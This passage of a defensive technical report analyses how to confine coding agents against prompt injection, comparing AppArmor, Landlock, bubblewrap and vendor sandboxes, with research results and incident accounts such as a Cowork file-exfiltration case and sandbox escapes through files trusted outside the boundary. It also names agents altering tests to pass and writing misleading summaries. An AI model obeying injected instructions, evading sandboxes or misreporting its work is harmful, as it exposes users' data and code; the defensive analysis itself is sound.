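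The data consists of 600 synthetic requests to agents at an invented company with six departments. Each request's label lists the minimum permissions it needs, out of a possible 15. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a fairly small language model suited to classifying text, on 500 requests and tested it on the other 100. The agent received a permission only if both the classifier and the department's fixed limit allowed it.

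Each permission was worth one to three points depending on its risk, and an agent with every permission would have 31. The department limits alone removed 27.9% of that total, and adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%. This left an average of about 4.9 points per task, of which about half a point was unnecessary.

The 84.4% includes permissions that the system should have granted, and an agent with no permissions would score 100%. In the test set, 23% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Before the experiments, Noyan set a 10% limit on such failures by the classifier and a minimum precision of 0.90, but no configuration met both criteria. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples, withheld a needed permission from only 11% of tasks but granted more unnecessary permissions.

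All 600 requests in the experiment were legitimate, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker who can alter the task description could get the classifier to grant more access. Noyan acknowledges that this might work. For Dana's request, such a classifier could decide whether the agent gets access to GitHub, but it would not identify that git has to write to `.git/index`.

*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) describes a system that chooses an agent's tools in a similar way. The system assigns the user's first message to one of six task types and removes the tools that type doesn't need. For summarising tasks, it removed 73% of the tools. But on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, the attack success rate fell only from 90.3% to 88.9%, presumably because the successful attacks used tools that the tasks needed anyway.

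### From a request to kernel rules

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to generating a kernel policy for each task. It has a language model write rules in a small language designed for the purpose. The rules run in the kernel through eBPF, a way of loading small, checked programs, so they don't depend on AppArmor or seccomp. They can also refer to earlier events, such as a rule that stops an agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since the last edit.

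In a safety test with 361 workplace tasks, the model wrote the rules from the task description alone, before the agent started. Without the rules, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. With them, ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78 of those tasks but also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without them.

This result has limited relevance to prompt injection because the benchmark's tasks ask for something with an unsafe side effect, such as sending out credentials. The model could often see the danger in the task description and write a rule against it. Dana's request mentions only a failing test and a branch. If the danger is in a comment that the agent reads later, the model can't write a specific rule against it in advance, and only a policy that denies everything the task doesn't need would help.

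### Commands that nobody predicted

Agents choose their commands as they work, so an agent might search the code with `grep` on one run and with a program the profile doesn't permit on the next. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) argues that fixed policies are often too loose, too tight or both for such open-ended tasks.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve coding agents on 89 terminal tasks, first with root access and an open network, then under the same strict policy for every task. The policy removed root access, made most of the file system read-only and allowed network access only to listed destinations. Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Faults in a few of the benchmark's automatic checks slightly exaggerate the losses.

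Of the 89 tasks, seven were impossible because the policy forbade something they required. The benchmark's own solution worked unchanged for 50, and the researchers wrote a different solution that complied with the policy for the other 32. A recording of one successful run can therefore make a task seem to need more access than it does. Before widening a profile, Dana should check whether the agent could do the same work with the access it already has.

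Some denials need no response. The test program pytest tries to save a cache in the folder `.pytest_cache`, which Dana's profile doesn't permit, so it prints a warning and continues. Permitting the folder to keep the log clean would be harmless. A denial that stops the agent during urgent work is riskier, because the quickest fix is to add a wildcard or let a program run unconfined. Profiles are rarely narrowed again afterward, since an unnecessary permission causes no errors.

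Better error messages can reduce this pressure. An AppArmor denial usually gives the model only "Permission denied", which may not be enough to identify the rule it broke. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, agents complied after 97.7% of detected violations when given an explanation, compared with 31.4% when given a generic refusal. A harness could add similar explanations by reading AppArmor's log. An agent following an attacker's instructions may respond differently.

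Joos and Pradel instead let a language model decide during the task which operations to allow. Their system starts with 60 fixed rules that allow common operations, such as running system programs. When the agent's commands attempt anything else, the kernel pauses the system call until the model approves or refuses it. The model receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason and the requested operation. It can allow a change to the shell's start-up file if the user asked for a new search path, and refuse the same change if the user asked for an edit to the README.

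Across 340 test attacks, this reduced the attack success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. It caused only 0.25% of harmless tool calls to fail, which is far less disruptive than most fixed policies. But the decision depends partly on text that an attacker may have influenced, including the agent's own explanation. The model can also extend an approval to a whole folder for the rest of the run, so one mistaken approval can expose many files.

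### Changing profile between phases

Suppose the agent finds that the test fails because a package is missing. Installing it requires network access and permission to write to `.venv`, neither of which the `fix` profile grants. Adding both to `fix` would leave them available to every later test run. A third phase keeps them separate:

| Phase | Writable | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Install | `.venv` and a temporary folder | The package registry, through the proxy |
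| Fix | Code, tests and git's commit data | None |
| Push | git's record of the remote branches | The project's repository, through the proxy |

Packages may run their own scripts during the install phase, so the install profile should give no access to Dana's secrets or, where the package tools allow it, to the project's code. Once the package is installed, its code runs under `fix` without a network connection.

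Wang and Zheng suggest a general rule that no stage of a task should have both network access and exposure to untrusted content. Dana's push phase roughly follows this rule, because it sends the commits without interpreting them and no model chooses its command. However, the branch still contains whatever the agent wrote while it was exposed to untrusted content.

The agent must not be able to switch phases itself. In the example, only the harness's profile has a rule for starting `agent-push`, so a command under `fix` can't move itself into the `push` profile. A long-running program can also change its own profile through the `change_profile` interface, if its current profile permits this. According to the AppArmor manual, the change is permanent, and rules can limit which profiles the program may choose. The interface suits a program that gives up rights as it runs, but it would be unsafe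 to let code that reads untrusted text choose a profile with more rights.

Changing the profile for new commands doesn't affect commands already running. A background process left over from the fix phase would keep its permission to write git's commit data, and could replace the commit just before the push. The harness should end all processes from one phase before it starts the next.

### Fixing the policy before the agent reads anything

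The user's request is usually the most trustworthy text in a task, so the profile should be based on it and written before the agent reads anything else. If a model writes the profile after reading a bug report, the report's author can influence the permissions. An attacker could write in the report that the tests need access to another server, which might look like ordinary documentation. If the model then added that access to the profile, the kernel would enforce the profile correctly and still allow the attack.

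Even the request may contain untrusted text. Joos and Pradel point out that some automated systems build the task description from an issue and its comments. A policy generator for Dana's task should receive the sentence Dana wrote and perhaps a reviewed version of the project's configuration, but not the issue's discussion.

The policy also has to be stored where the agent cannot write. The agent normally cannot write to `/etc/apparmor.d`, but a profile can include rules from any file. If an include points into the project folder, the agent could write its own permissions, which would take effect the next time someone loads the profile. The agent also should not be able to write to the launchers, the seccomp rules inside them or the proxy's list of destinations.

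The log needs careful review too, because the agent can add entries to it by attempting actions. If Dana runs `aa-logprof` after a session in which an injected instruction tried to read SSH keys, the tool will show a prompt to allow or deny that access. In enforce mode the default is Deny, but someone working through dozens of these prompts could still allow it.

Later changes are safe if they can only remove rights. For example, a process can add another seccomp filter, and ActPlane lets an agent add rules for itself but not weaken the rules loaded before the agent started. An agent that needs more access has to ask someone outside the task, such as Dana.

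### Should a person or a model write it?

Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has no developer to write its policy, only a user who makes a request and may know little about security. They suggest policy assistants, which are language models that ask the user about gaps in the request.

Much of the information needed to write a profile is in the project. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files that 64 popular projects provide for agents. Of the 1,127 instructions about observable actions, 73.6% couldn't become rules without knowledge of the project or the task. For example, a kernel can't enforce "Run the full test suite before committing" until someone finds out which command runs the tests, which a model can look up in seconds.

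A model translated 607 such instructions into ActPlane rules for about $0.03 each, compared with the researchers' estimate of $11 for a programmer to write one rule. All 607 compiled within two attempts, but a rule that compiles can still be wrong. In a test with 38 of the instructions, ActPlane detected 77.2% of violations and wrongly intervened in 18 of 76 compliant cases, almost always because a rule was too broad. After the model saw the violations it had missed and revised the rules once, detection rose to 94.7%.

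Zheng and colleagues compare models with people only on cost, so their study doesn't settle who writes better rules. People's record of writing rules is not especially good. Most of the denylists Chen and Lin collected had gaps, and a tired developer can approve log entries as carelessly as permission prompts. But a person does have the advantage of knowing what they wanted the agent to do.

For an occasional task like Dana's, it is probably most practical for a person to write and test a general profile, and for a model to remove whatever the particular request doesn't need. Noyan's system combines its department limits and classifier this way, so a classifier mistake can block work but can't allow anything beyond the limits. The trimmed profile should also pass the project's tests before anyone enforces it.

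Dana can then focus on the few rules that matter most: those that permit connecting to a network destination, accessing a file with secrets, running an unconfined program, or writing to a file that another program will later execute.

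## Which of these mechanisms do deployed agents use?

Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and NVIDIA's OpenShell can all confine an agent's commands on Linux. Their sandboxes combine Landlock, seccomp filters, namespaces and network proxies. Their documentation mentions AppArmor mostly because Ubuntu's default policy can stop these sandboxes from starting, and none of it describes an AppArmor profile as the main boundary.

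A namespace gives a process its own version of part of the system, such as the folder tree or the network. Claude Code and Codex create namespaces with bubblewrap, a small program that normally needs no administrator rights. For each command, bubblewrap builds a folder tree in which the project is writable and most other folders are read-only. It can also start the command without access to the outside network, so traffic can leave only through a proxy the harness controls.

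### The default limits

The table draws on Anthropic's documentation of the Claude Code sandbox, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Cursor's *Run Modes* and *sandbox.json reference*, and NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*. OpenShell runs an existing agent, such as Claude Code, inside a sandbox and is not an agent itself.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | OpenShell |
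|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement on Linux | Namespaces and a proxy; seccomp filter optional | Namespaces and a seccomp filter; proxy optional | Landlock, a seccomp filter and namespaces | Landlock, a seccomp filter and a proxy |
| On by default | No | Yes | Yes, in the recommended mode | Yes |
| Commands can read | Almost everything the user can | Everything the user can | Most of what the user can | System folders, the working folder and `/tmp` |
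| Commands can write | The project and a temporary folder | The project and temporary folders | The project and temporary folders | The working folder and `/tmp` |
| Commands can contact | Nothing until someone approves a domain | Nothing | Nearly 100 domains that developers often need | Listed destinations, from listed programs |
| Outside the boundary | File and web tools, hooks, added tool servers, approved retries | Added tool servers, approved commands | Web fetches, added tool servers, approved commands | The supervisor and proxy, but not the agent |

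All four limit writing in much the same way, but the three coding agents let commands read far more than Dana's profile did. Codex's sandbox mounts the whole file system read-only and then makes specific folders writable, according to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*. Cursor's default setting lets commands read the user's SSH key folder. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's default lets commands read credential files, and the sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to protect.

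These agents therefore depend on the network limit to keep secrets on the machine. Codex has the strictest default, because its commands have no network access. Cursor's default allowlist includes github.com, google.com and every subdomain of googleapis.com, so that package managers and other tools work without prompts. Some of these sites accept uploads from anyone with an account. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let an attacker send data out.

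OpenShell's proxy, like Dana's, keeps credentials away from the commands that use them. The agent gets a placeholder instead of the real key, and the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key only in requests to approved destinations. Claude Code offers this as an option.

OpenShell's sandbox is the only one of the four that limits network access by program as well as by destination. Each rule pairs a destination with the programs that may contact it, so a policy can let git reach GitHub but refuse Python. OpenShell also records a fingerprint of each program file and refuses the connection if the file later changes. But a rule can also match the program that started the one connecting, so a rule that names a shell may cover everything the shell starts.

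Its seccomp filter refuses many of the calls in Dana's policy, including `ptrace`, `io_uring_setup` and the calls that mount file systems. It also blocks `memfd_create`, which creates a file that exists only in memory. This probably helps the network rules, since a program started from such a file has no ordinary path to check.

By default, OpenShell may not enforce every rule a policy author adds. Its proxy only logs violations of rules about individual web requests until someone switches it to enforcement. OpenShell won't start without a basic set of Landlock restrictions, but it may skip some of the author's additional file rules if it can't apply them. A separate setting makes those rules mandatory.

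### Ways out of the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's own tools for reading and editing files follow Claude Code's permission rules instead, so a sandbox rule that stops `cat` from reading a file doesn't stop the Read tool. Hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points) have the user's full access.

If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. The user or the automated reviewer decides, depending on the mode. But if the command matches an allow rule the developer has written, the retry runs outside the sandbox without a prompt, as it would under a Codex allow rule.

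Codex asks for approval when a command needs to use the network or write outside the project. Cursor sends commands that can't run in its sandbox to a classifier. The operating system enforces the limits reliably in each product, but a tired user or a mistaken reviewer can still approve an exception.

Developers can close most of these exits. Claude Code has a setting that forbids retries outside the sandbox and another that stops the program from starting if the sandbox isn't available. Without the second, commands run unsandboxed if a dependency is missing. Codex can run without approval prompts while keeping its sandbox, in which case it has to work within the sandbox's limits. OpenAI's policy for its own staff permits only Codex's two sandboxed modes and requires approval for unfamiliar domains, according to *Running Codex safely*.

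The cloud version of Codex avoids some exceptions by splitting the work into phases, much as Dana's profile does. The setup phase can use the network and any secrets the user has configured. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

### Anthropic's move from approvals to boundaries

According to Anthropic's May 2026 account, the company added the operating system sandbox to Claude Code after finding that users approved about 93% of permission requests. Permission prompts then fell by 84%. The prompts were supposed to limit both the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better models make failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access.

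Cursor had a similar reason for its sandbox. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland et al., 2026) reports that sandboxed agents stopped for approval 40% less often. Both figures measure interruptions, not attacks. A sandbox can therefore make an agent more convenient, which matters because developers tend to turn off protections that slow them down. By February 2026, about a third of requests on the platforms Cursor supported ran in its sandbox.

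Anthropic chose a different boundary for each of three products:

- The chat service claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers in temporary containers. They use gVisor, a program that handles most system calls itself so that few reach the host's kernel.
- Claude Code uses the sandbox described above, because developers need it to work with their own files and tools and can usually understand a shell command.
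- Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine with its own kernel. Many of its users can't judge a shell command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that doesn't depend on their approval.

At first, Cowork's entire agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no process outside could grant it an exception. But if the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't explain the problem, so Anthropic moved the harness out and left code execution inside.

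The standard components worked in all three products, but parts Anthropic built itself failed. In one case, a file in a Cowork user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key for Anthropic's API. The agent followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the connection because Cowork needs that API. Anthropic then changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token.

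Three other reports concerned Claude Code's startup. Claude Code read configuration from a project's folder before asking whether the user trusted the project. In the simplest case, it ran a command that an attacker had put there. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer. A sandbox around the agent's later commands wouldn't have helped, because the harness itself ran the attacker's command.

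Anthropic also concludes that only network and file limits would have reliably stopped Claude from sending out login credentials in the February 2026 exercise. Claude Code's default sandbox would have required approval before connecting to an unfamiliar destination, but it would still have let commands read the credentials.

### NVIDIA's required controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that tests the company's AI systems by attacking them, considers three controls mandatory. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives the reasons:

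| Required control | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Block network access except to known destinations | An attacker sending data out or controlling the machine remotely |
| Block writes outside the project | Changes to startup files and programs that later run outside the sandbox |
| Block writes to agent configuration, wherever it is | Changes to hooks, tool servers and instructions that affect later sessions |

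The last control also applies inside the project. NVIDIA says the agent shouldn't be able to change these files even with the user's approval, so the user has to edit them by hand.

The coding agents' defaults meet this requirement to different degrees. Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from changing its settings, hooks and skills (folders of instructions and scripts for particular jobs), and the developer can't exempt individual files. Codex makes its configuration folders and all of `.git` read-only, so even an ordinary commit needs approval. Cursor protects its settings files but leaves the folders for rules, commands and skills writable. NVIDIA warns about skills because they can contain code, and about rule files because they can influence the agent for a long time.

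Protecting a file by name can also fail when the file doesn't exist yet. Until a fix in March 2026, Codex protected an existing `.codex` folder, but if there wasn't one, a command could create it and put new settings inside.

NVIDIA also recommends blocking reads outside the project, keeping secrets out of the agent's environment, and using a separate kernel. It advises asking the user every time an action would break the sandbox's limits, and considers it inadequate to let one approval cover later actions. Claude Code doesn't follow this advice, because its ordinary approval for a domain lasts for the rest of the session. Asking every time would bring back more of the approval fatigue the sandbox was meant to reduce.

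### Why restrict files and destinations instead of commands?

NVIDIA argues for operating system limits because, unlike the harness's checks, they also cover any program that an approved command starts. It therefore expects these limits to make command blocks largely redundant, but still considers the blocks useful in case the sandbox is misconfigured.

Coding agents also create new programs when they write scripts, compile code and install packages, and a developer can't list these programs in advance. The folders and sites that a project needs change much less often.

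The products still use command lists to some extent. Even when Claude Code automatically approves sandboxed commands, it applies deny rules, and a rule can require approval for `git push`.

### Why not use AppArmor for the sandbox?

The vendors don't compare their sandboxes with AppArmor in detail, but the practical reasons for not using it are fairly clear. Loading an AppArmor profile requires administrator rights, which many developers don't have on a company computer, while a harness can apply Landlock or start bubblewrap as an ordinary user. AppArmor profiles also don't work on Linux systems that use SELinux instead.

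Agent sandboxes have to change often because a developer may open a different project, add a second folder during a session or allow one more site. Claude Code applies changes to its file rules starting with the next command. With AppArmor, the harness would need either a general profile prepared in advance or a privileged helper to load new profiles, and the helper would be another program to protect from the agent.

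Small projects choose the simpler mechanisms for similar reasons. In *I was afraid of agents yolo mode for half a year*, rivik describes a Landlock wrapper that makes everything except the project read-only. The USB devices and phone emulators rivik works with were awkward to use from a container, and rivik wanted a tool without containers or namespaces.

Landlock also makes it awkward to block a file inside an allowed folder, because its rules grant access to a folder and everything below it. Cursor lets users hide files by listing them in `.cursorignore`. On Linux, it has to find those files and cover each one with an unreadable copy, which Haugland and colleagues describe as the slowest part of the sandbox. They would have preferred to check each path as a command used it, but a seccomp filter can't read paths. AppArmor can make this check with a single deny rule.

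Codex used Landlock by default until version 0.115 and now keeps it only as a fallback. Bubblewrap lets Codex make a project writable, block one folder inside it, and make a subfolder of the blocked folder writable again. Codex uses bubblewrap for policies with such nested exceptions because the Landlock fallback can't represent them.

### AppArmor on Ubuntu

Ubuntu 24.04 and later use AppArmor to restrict which programs can create user namespaces, because the namespaces expose more of the kernel to attack. Bubblewrap needs user namespaces to build its sandbox, so the default policy can stop it from working. According to the small project *ai-jail 1.16.2*, the restriction affects every tool that creates these namespaces without root access.

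The usual solution is another AppArmor profile, which gives bubblewrap the permission it needs. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Ubuntu 25.04 includes this profile, while users of 24.04 may have to install it themselves. In the version that Anthropic describes, the profile applies only to bubblewrap, not to the agent's commands. AppArmor then lets the sandbox start, and the sandbox's own mechanisms restrict the agent.

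AppArmor profiles attach by path, so this solution can fail when a program runs from a path the profile doesn't cover. When Codex switched to bubblewrap, it used a bundled copy. Ubuntu's profile covered only `/usr/bin/bwrap`, so the bundled copy couldn't create its namespaces, according to a note in OpenAI's code repository. Codex now looks for an installed copy first.

Cursor's desktop version includes a suitable profile, but its command-line version doesn't. Some users have also had trouble with the setup. In a 2026 forum post, *Terminal Sandbox Issue Linux*, one user reported that the sandbox still failed after installation because Cursor's profile lacked several rules.

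Developers can also turn off the namespace restriction for the entire machine. This lets the agent's sandbox run, but it also lets every other program create user namespaces. OpenAI suggests doing this only if the profile is unavailable or doesn't help.

### Containers and Canonical's OpenShell package

An agent in a container may depend on AppArmor and seccomp even if its developer never configures them. Bubblewrap often can't run inside Docker. When it can't, OpenAI advises developers to turn off Codex's sandbox and rely on the container, whose rules then become the agent's main boundary. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could still steal anything inside the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

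Docker's default seccomp filter blocks about 44 system calls, according to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*. On hosts that use AppArmor, Docker also applies a general profile called `docker-default`, which protects sensitive parts of the host but permits most ordinary file and network access inside the container. It therefore allows much more than a profile written for one task would. Anthropic's example of a more secure container removes all Linux capabilities, disconnects the network and adds a custom seccomp filter, but doesn't include a custom AppArmor profile.

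Ubuntu's post *Developing with AI on Ubuntu* also recommends containers and virtual machines over hand-written profiles. It suggests running agents in LXD, Ubuntu's container and virtual machine manager, or in Multipass, a simpler tool for virtual machines. It points out that an agent's built-in sandbox shares the host's kernel, may inherit secrets from environment variables, and doesn't protect the user when they switch to a different agent. The post doesn't mention AppArmor, although LXD gives its containers AppArmor profiles by default.

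In June 2026, Canonical, which develops Ubuntu, announced that developers could install OpenShell as a snap, a type of Ubuntu package. Strictly confined snaps use AppArmor and seccomp to limit what a program can do. Canonical's *Securing AI agent workflows on Ubuntu with the new NVIDIA OpenShell snap* (2026) mentions "confinement" but doesn't name either mechanism or specify how strict the package's limits are. Even a strict snap would apply one general AppArmor policy to OpenShell, and developers would still have to set the limits for each agent's task in OpenShell.

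## What can an injected instruction still do with permitted commands?

An AppArmor profile or a vendor's sandbox does not block an injected instruction that requires only the programs, files and destinations the user's task also requires.

Confinement guarantees that a process can affect only what its boundary allows. Authorization determines whether the user wanted a particular action. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fully confined agent can still do something nobody authorized. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the user authorized there.

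### Permitted, needed and wanted actions

The limits of a profile are easiest to see with three sets of actions:

- P contains the actions the profile permits.
- T contains the actions the task needs.
- A contains the actions the attacker wants.

An action here means an operation that the kernel handles, such as writing to `prices.py` under the `fix` profile. The examples come from Dana's task of fixing a failing test and pushing the result to GitHub.

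| Where the action falls | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In A, outside P | Reading Dana's SSH keys | The kernel refuses it |
| In A and P, outside T | Editing a source file unrelated to the test | It succeeds, but a narrower profile could stop it |
| In both A and T | Editing the source file that contains the bug | It succeeds under any profile that permits the task |
| In T, outside P | Git's occasional tidying after a commit | The kernel refuses it, which is a false denial |

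The profile blocks A \ P (the attacker's actions outside P) and allows A ∩ P (those inside it). Narrowing P blocks more of the attacker's actions, but P must contain all of T to permit the whole task. Even the narrowest such profile, P = T, therefore allows A ∩ T.

A rule that looks at one action alone cannot tell whether the action serves the user or an attacker. If the task needs the action, the rule has to allow it, so it also allows the same action when an injected instruction causes it. To separate the two cases, a check needs more information, such as what the agent did earlier, which text led it to act, or what the new contents of a file would do.

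The kernel's coarse checks make the overlap larger. Dana would regard correctly fixing `prices.py` and adding a hidden flaw to it as completely different actions, but AppArmor treats both as a process under `fix` writing to the same path.

Attackers usually care about an outcome, and there may be several ways to reach it. A profile prevents the outcome only if every way requires at least one action the profile doesn't permit.

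### Eight injected goals against Dana's profile

Suppose an attacker has planted instructions in a source comment and controls every command the agent proposes while fixing the test. The table assumes that the harness's own file tools have the same limits as `fix` and that the agent has no separate web tool.

| Attacker's goal | Stopped? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read Dana's private SSH key | Yes | No rule in `fix` covers the folder that holds it |
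| Install a program | Mostly | `fix` has no network access, can't write to `.venv` or system folders, and can't execute program files it has written. It can still run new Python scripts |
| Contact an unknown server | Yes | `fix` has no network rule, its seccomp filter refuses internet sockets, and the proxy used for the push accepts only the project's repository |
| Delete the repository | Only on GitHub | Write permission includes deletion, so the local files and history are exposed. Only one fixed push command reaches GitHub |
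| Commit a harmful change | No | The task needs permission to edit code and commit it |
| Send repository data to GitHub | No | Pushing commits is part of the task. The proxy limits them to one repository |
| Alter the test so that it passes | No | The tests are writable, because the mistake may be in the test |
| Write a misleading summary | No | The summary is text from the model, and displaying it needs no operation that `fix` restricts |

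The profile works well against injected instructions that require something outside the project, but it does little against those that can be carried out entirely within it, because the agent has to be able to change the project.

The SSH key is safe because of where it is stored. If someone had saved a private key inside the project under an ordinary name, `fix` would let the agent read it, since the only secrets rule covers files called `.env`. If the agent deleted the local repository, Dana would lose any work that isn't on GitHub yet, but the loss would be small if the agent was working on a disposable copy.

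Knowledge of the task can move an action out of P, as with the altered test. If Dana already knows that the test is right and the code is wrong, a rule can make the test folder read-only. The agent then can't weaken the test, but it could still write code that works only for the tested example.

The profile blocks the usual ways of installing software, but an attacker who only needs what the software does may be able to get the same result with a Python script that stays within the profile's file and network limits.

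### How much does narrowing remove?

For agents that act through a fixed set of tools, narrowing that set can help a lot. The *AgentDojo* benchmark includes a defence in which a model picks the relevant tools from the task description before the agent reads anything else. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates the results for 76 of the benchmark's tasks. With the defence, the attack success rate fell from 45.7% to 6.5%, while benign utility stayed about the same, going from 67.1% to 69.7%. The agent used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the attacker didn't adapt to the defence.

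Many AgentDojo tasks only require reading, while the attacker wants to send or change something, so the task and the attack often need different tools. In about 17% of the benchmark's test cases, however, the tools the task needs are also enough for the attack. Restricting an agent to the tools its task needs also depends on how precisely the system identifies those tools. Sidik and Rokach's system, which sorted requests into six broad types, barely reduced successful attacks on the same benchmark.

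Coding tasks are harder. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) tested agents on five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing test suite. The injected text was an instruction to run one of the project's own utilities or write to a project file. Either action could be reasonable in other maintenance work, but the repair required neither.

With no policy, the agents carried out the injected action in 47 of 75 runs. A fixed denylist of familiar dangers, such as secrets files and destructive commands, only reduced this to 46, because the attacks used ordinary project operations that weren't on the list. A policy written for the specific task, before the agents read any untrusted text, reduced it to 33.

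The injected actions were outside T, so an ideal policy would have stopped all of them. But someone who writes a policy before reading the code can't know exactly which lines need to change, so they must permit a wider group of edits. The remaining attacks used those extra permitted edits.

A narrow policy can also block the task. The agents completed 72 of 75 repairs without a policy and 68 with the task-specific one. In another set of runs, where each agent had its own permissions, two repairs failed because the policy omitted permission to edit the source code.

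A developer can look for excess permissions by experiment. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a test that removes one requested permission through the sandbox's configuration and checks whether the resulting software still passes its functional tests. If it does, that repair didn't need the permission, though another might. The test measures need directly, unlike a log recorded in complain mode.

### The confused deputy

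The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident on a commercial time-sharing system, described in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*. The system's compiler had permission to write to its own folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the compiler's folder. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

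Hardy argues that the code that wrote the output was correct. The trouble was that the compiler had two sources of authority, the user's rights and its own, and no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. Checking for the billing file's name wouldn't have solved this, because the folder contained other sensitive files and might gain more.

Hardy's solution was a capability, which both identifies a file and grants access to it. The compiler would use one capability for its statistics and another, supplied by the user, for the debugging output. A user with no access to the billing file couldn't supply a capability for it.

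An agent has a similar problem. It may edit the code because Dana asked it to or because an attacker put an instruction in a source file comment. Either way, the edit uses Dana's authority, and the system call doesn't identify the text that prompted it. To apply Hardy's solution, the harness would have to trace each action to the text that prompted it, which is difficult because a model bases its output on all the text in its prompt.

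David C therefore distinguishes language models from classical confused deputies, which developers can fix. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice. David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under a strict version of this rule, an agent that had read a stranger's bug report could no longer edit Dana's code, because the stranger can't edit it. That would rule out much of what people use coding agents for.

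A less drastic option is to give each agent only the permissions it needs for its part of the work. Bouras and colleagues used four agents in every run: one coordinated, one ran the tests, one edited the code and one checked the result. With permissions divided this way, the injected action succeeded in 3 of 75 runs, compared with 33 when all four agents shared the same permissions under the task-specific policy. Only the editing agent could change the source code, and it hadn't read the test output that contained the malicious text.

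The check also considers which agent is requesting the action, so this is consistent with the limit on rules that look at one action alone. It works only when the attacker's text reaches an agent that lacks the permission the attack needs. All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`, a project file of instructions that the harness loads automatically. The researchers generally trace such failures to permissions broader than an agent's task required, or to injected text that influenced which permissions the coordinating agent granted.

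The results come from small projects and one model, Qwen3.5-Flash, so the exact rates may not carry over to other agents. The checks cover only the agents' tool calls, not the code that a permitted test command runs, so the system still needs kernel rules.

### Data that leaves through a permitted destination

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instructions to collect private data and send it somewhere the attacker can reach. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of attack.

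One permitted service can give an agent untrusted instructions, private data and a way to publish that data. Willison's example is GitHub's official tool server for agents, which could read public issues, look inside private repositories and create pull requests (proposed changes to a project). Anyone can file a public issue, and a pull request can make private data public. A network rule that permitted only GitHub wouldn't have prevented the leak, because every step used GitHub.

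Allowing an address can also permit more than the developer intended. Wang and Zheng note that an agent with legitimate access to an address may be able to reach an attacker's endpoint there. Anthropic's Cowork had a related weakness when files were sent to another account on a permitted service using an attacker's key. A rule about destinations has to identify the account or repository, as Dana's proxy does, and not just the machine.

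Wang and Zheng also argue that confining a single process can't break Willison's combination, because a legitimate step often needs all three ingredients. Dana's separate phases keep untrusted text away from the network, but the commit still carries data from one phase to the next. If the project folder contains a spreadsheet of customer orders that git ignores, an injected instruction could make the agent copy some of it into a source file, and the push would send it to GitHub.

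The attacker benefits only if they can read the repository. Anybody could read the new branch in a public repository, but the attacker would need an account with access to read it in a private one. The proxy prevents the agent from pushing to a different repository instead. The best protection is to keep private data out of the folder or deny the agent access to it, since fixing a test rarely requires real customer orders.

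According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Novee Security reported in July 2026 that agents from three vendors made decisions that each looked safe but could cause harm when a later stage published or trusted the result.

### Files that a program outside the boundary later trusts

A profile restricts the processes it applies to, but it doesn't restrict how other programs later use the files those processes write. When Dana opens the project in an editor or runs the tests in an ordinary terminal, those programs have all of Dana's rights, so code the agent wrote can run without the profile's limits.

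*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, Pillar Security, July 2026) reported that agents in four coding tools could escape their sandboxes, mostly by writing files that trusted programs outside the sandbox later used.

Dana's profile protects several files of this kind, including git's hooks, the `.github` folder and the installed packages, but it has gaps. The pattern `[^.]**` excludes hidden files and folders only at the top of the project, so the agent can still create them deeper down, where an editor might load settings from them. The agent can also write to build scripts and test configuration, because their names don't start with a dot.

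The profile also leaves `AGENTS.md` writable. An injected instruction could make the agent copy it into that file, where it could influence every later session, even after someone deletes the original comment. In Bouras and colleagues' test with the shared task-specific policy, injections in `AGENTS.md` also succeeded more often than those in source comments (11 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15). Dana can add a deny rule for this file without affecting the task.

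More deny rules can protect files that the task doesn't need to change, but not the source code, which the agent has to change and somebody will eventually run. That code may run before anyone reviews it, because many projects automatically test every new branch on a server. It would then have whatever access the project gives its automated tests.

### Corrupted work

The agent may also produce bad work and present it as good. This can be more useful than access to Dana's computer for an attacker who wants a weakness in Dana's software. It requires only the permissions the agent needs to make a real repair.

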